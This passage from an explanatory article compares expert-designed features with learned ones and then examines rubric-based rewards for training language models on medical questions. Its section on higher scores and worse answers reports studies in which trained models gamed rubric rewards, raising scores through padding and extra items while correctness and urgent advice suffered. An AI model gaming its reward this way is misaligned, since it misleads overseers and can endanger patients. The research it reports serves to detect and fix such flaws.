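Chess suits learned features partly because training data is easy to generate. Stockfish's developers train their networks on hundreds of billions of positions scored by another chess engine. A hospital can't generate patient data this way, so a short list of features from experts can still help there.

Concept bottlenecks fall somewhere in between. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that bottlenecks needed far fewer training images to match an ordinary network. But each image came with 10 extra labels from radiologists, so the reduction is worthwhile only when images are scarcer than experts' time.

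The rules of chess also stay the same, so a pattern the network learned last year is still valid. But hospitals buy new scanners and start to see different patients. Koh and colleagues report that models guided to learn the right concepts can cope better with some of these changes. A bone spur still means the same thing on an image from a new scanner, even if the pixels look different. Named features don't protect a model when what they indicate changes, as could happen with contact in the COVID records.

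How much people need to inspect the system matters too. Stockfish's developers could give up readable features because they can test any change over tens of thousands of games. A doctor has to decide about one patient, often long before the outcome is known, and a named concept gives her something to check. This helps only if the program really uses the concept, so leakage matters more in a clinic than a small loss of accuracy might.

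When it isn't clear which approach is better, a designer with enough data can train an ordinary network alongside a strict concept bottleneck. If the ordinary network is much more accurate on new cases, the experts' list may be missing something. The network may also be relying on a shortcut, so the designer should repeat the comparison on cases from another hospital before adding a side channel or going back to the experts.

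## Do written rubrics for language models have the same limits?

A language model can learn by trial and error. It writes several answers to a question, something scores them, and training makes answers like the best ones more likely. This works well for maths and programming, where a program can check the result. No program can check medical advice that way, so developers have turned to rubrics, lists of criteria that often come from experts. A second language model, the judge, checks which criteria each answer meets.

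Rubrics can help even where a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in maths solutions even when the final answer is correct.

### How a rubric produces a score

A common formula adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides by the most points it could earn:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_is_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

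Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the number of points for that criterion, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention. Here is an invented rubric with two possible sets of points:

| Criterion | First points | Second points | Answer A | Answer B |
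|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a doctor must see the baby today | 8 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists signs of an emergency | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests frequent feeds | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests light clothing | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Score with first points** | | | **10/16 (63%)** | **8/16 (50%)** |
| **Score with second points** | | | **7/13 (54%)** | **8/13 (62%)** |

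With the second set of points, answer B wins although it leaves out what the parent most needs to know. The rubric could also take off 5 points for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for babies, but only if its writer thought of aspirin.

A rubric's criteria are hand-designed features, and its points are stated weights. The judge detects features that people have named, as the first part of a concept bottleneck does. Many rubrics are each written for a single question, so the writer can think about a real case and doesn't need to list everything that could matter.

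But experts have to provide more for a rubric than for apprenticeship scheduling. The rubric's writer usually supplies the weights as well as the features, and nobody corrects them against a record of expert decisions.

### HealthBench and its doctors

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, most of which were generated by language models. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The doctors came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

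The original judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI checked it with macro F1, which averages how well two graders match on the criteria an answer meets and on those it misses, with a maximum of 1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against doctors. Doctors scored 0.57 to 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic, so the judge agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed among themselves.

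That is a modest standard. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors, usually two, judged whether an answer met a criterion, and found that the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of them. Overall, the doctors marked 77% of criteria as met. Two doctors marking criteria as met at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

Differences between individual doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict doctors don't explain the disagreement. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a question was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, although ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

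These doctors were applying existing criteria, so the figures don't measure how often they would disagree about which criteria to include or how many points to give each one.

*ClinConsensus* also tested whether doctors' own answers meet doctors' criteria. A team of 141 doctors in China built 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. Other doctors wrote answers for 285 of the cases, and a separate group graded those answers. They met only 34% of the criteria.

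The answers were not necessarily bad. Zheng and colleagues had removed cases that were easy for language models, and the doctors may have written briefly or left out obvious points. But the result suggests that a rubric lists what an ideal answer would contain, which can be very different from what doctors write. The family doctors in Plymouth likewise said they considered more features than their decisions showed.

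OpenAI has since added a harder test, HealthBench Professional. According to *MDIA* (2026), the test's 525 tasks come from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with a model. *MDIA* also reports that the best published score in May 2026 was 0.590, for ChatGPT for Clinicians. In July, *Cura 1T* (2026) reported 0.662 for a medical model of the same name, up from 0.503 before its medical training.

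### Using rubrics as a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. Their method works like this:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge scores each answer using the rubric.
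4. Training makes the answers that scored better than the rest of the group more likely.

The researchers tried two kinds of scoring. In the first, they fixed the weights at 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second, called implicit scoring, the judge received the criteria and their labels but gave the whole answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

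Implicit scoring gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights were easier to interpret but could be brittle. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well because they miss what a particular question requires.

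They also compared rubrics written by doctors with generated ones. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Generated rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
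| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Generated rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The doctors' rubrics had an advantage because the test also used rubrics written by HealthBench's doctors. Even so, generated rubrics did about as well when the program was given a reference answer, but worse without one. So an expert may not need to name the criteria if a program can extract them from a good answer, much as Yu and colleagues' program extracted features from medical articles.

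The importance labels made little difference. A model trained with the labels scored 37.2%, and one trained without them scored 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Small gaps mean little here, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another. The results fit Dawes's view that choosing the features matters more than weighting them, but the judge may have weighted the criteria itself when the labels were missing.

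### Higher scores and worse answers

HealthBench is itself a rubric, so higher scores on it could hide damage that rubrics tend to miss. A later Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), looked for such damage and separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

A weak judge model made serious mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models to check the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. In medical training, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a better one. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

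A better judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. When the three strong models used the rubrics to compare answers to medical questions, they preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of questions. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answer for 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
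| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed this problem of incomplete rewards.

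A program generated these training rubrics, so the result isn't direct evidence about experts. HealthBench's doctors did better at listing things to avoid or get right. Those items made up 22.5% of their rubrics' weight, but 76.1% still went to including content. The judges that worked without rubrics were also language models, and they could share mistakes that a doctor would notice.

### When the criteria are right but the sum is wrong

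*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used two sets of doctors' criteria to measure the damage. The first set, HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, measured coverage. The second set measured appropriateness, for example whether an answer clearly tells someone to get emergency care. The researchers trained a small model on other medical rubrics and had a language model grade it on both:

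| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on a weighted sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria for that conversation. One criterion was that advice to see a doctor shouldn't be lost in a long text.

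The researchers blame the practice of adding up scores, which lets easy criteria make up for a hard one. For example, a model needs medical reasoning to decide how urgent a case is, but almost none to add a reminder to drink water. They tested this by editing answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore increase its reward by replacing its most important advice with a mention of an extra item.

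Their solution is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. In the fever example, suppose that with the second set of points, the first two criteria form a group worth 7 points and the other three form a group worth 6. Answer A meets everything in the first group and scores 7 out of 13. Answer B meets everything in the second group and scores 6. It also lists emergency signs, but gets no credit for them because it never says to see a doctor today. Answer A is now ahead, although the criteria and their points haven't changed.

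This is strong evidence that good features aren't enough if the formula leaves out the procedure that connects them. A doctor rules out an emergency before giving advice about clothing, and no amount of clothing advice makes up for missing an emergency. Pathfinder had a similar problem when its designers combined Nathwani's knowledge with a bad formula.

Grouping solves only part of the problem, though. Regrouping the original criteria word for word recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care, but it recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining loss may come from missing criteria.

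Length alone doesn't explain the loss either, since shortening answers by 42% left appropriateness about the same. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional now adjusts its scores for length, but that may not be enough to catch answers that omit or obscure the main point.

The damage also depends on the subject. For creative and other writing, judges from two model families almost always preferred the model trained on a weighted sum, even when they weren't shown a rubric. These experiments used small models, so the effects could differ in the strongest ones.

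Developers can check for lower scores on individual cases as well as on average. One round of training for Cura 1T raised its HealthBench Professional score from 0.503 to 0.601, but a subset of cases got worse by 0.252. The developers undid the round, cleaned the training examples and tried again, reaching 0.634. Some cases will get worse by chance in any comparison, but a loss that large is worth investigating even when the average improves.

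Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list the model optimises for keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training begins. But leaving out criteria at random can't add one that nobody wrote, so developers also need ways to find missing criteria.

### Recovering criteria from people's choices

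A developer can show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and work out what their choices have in common, rather than ask them for criteria. This is close to policy capturing, except that the researcher doesn't have to choose the features in advance.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, named their method after Constitutional AI, which trains models using a written list of principles. Their method starts with people's choices and finds the principles:

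1. A language model looks at each pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often this gives the choice people made.
5. The program keeps the principles that predict people's choices best.

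Language models already share many of people's preferences, so it is hard to test on ordinary data whether the recovered principles capture those preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed people's choices, so that the answer they had rejected counted as the preferred one. On 324 pairs that the method hadn't used to find its principles, a language model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices on its own and 61% when it followed the principles. The principles captured part of the pattern in the choices, but far from all of it.

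Few people would put some of the recovered principles in a rubric. In two large collections of choices, "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to. Findeis and colleagues doubt that people consciously follow such a rule. They also warn that several lists could explain the same choices, and that a principle can predict a choice without being the reason for it. In 1960, Hoffman made much the same point about his formulas.

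In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features before considering which answers people chose. Their program turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other, much as apprenticeship scheduling does with tasks. From these differences, it learns 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how that feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

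The results vary greatly between collections:

| Where the choices came from | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, data for training assistants | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment, data on people's values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
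| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A developer who mixes these collections may train a model on conflicting preferences. The features also show which preferences a developer might not want to copy. For example, LMArena's users often voted for toxic content over refusals. When Movva and colleagues relabelled those examples, the resulting model did 37% better on a safety test, with no loss in general performance.

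The short lists still miss a lot. On average, they scored the preferred answer higher 67% of the time, compared with 77% for a neural network trained on the same choices. Guessing would give 50%. Some of what people respond to may be hard to describe in a few words, or too rare to be among the 32 features.

In Community Alignment, one of the collections, some people had also written down why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of these choices and used a language model to check whether the person's explanation matched any of the features that distinguished the two answers. The explanation matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted features that didn't apply to that pair.

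People's explanations were therefore related to the answers they compared. But this tests whether people can name a difference between two answers, not whether that difference decided their choice. Someone who preferred an answer for its length but praised its practical advice would still count as a match if the advice also differed. The people also weren't experts, and many of their explanations were brief, so not all of the remaining 40% show a lack of insight.

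Developers can combine written criteria with criteria recovered from preferences between answers. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as a model's total rubric score rose. They used overall preferences to find aspects missing from the rubric, then added these to the reward. In tests on chat, science and medicine, this generally produced better answers than training on a single reward or simply combining several. An expert could check the additions before training, since preferences can reveal a missing safety criterion but also a liking for needlessly long answers.
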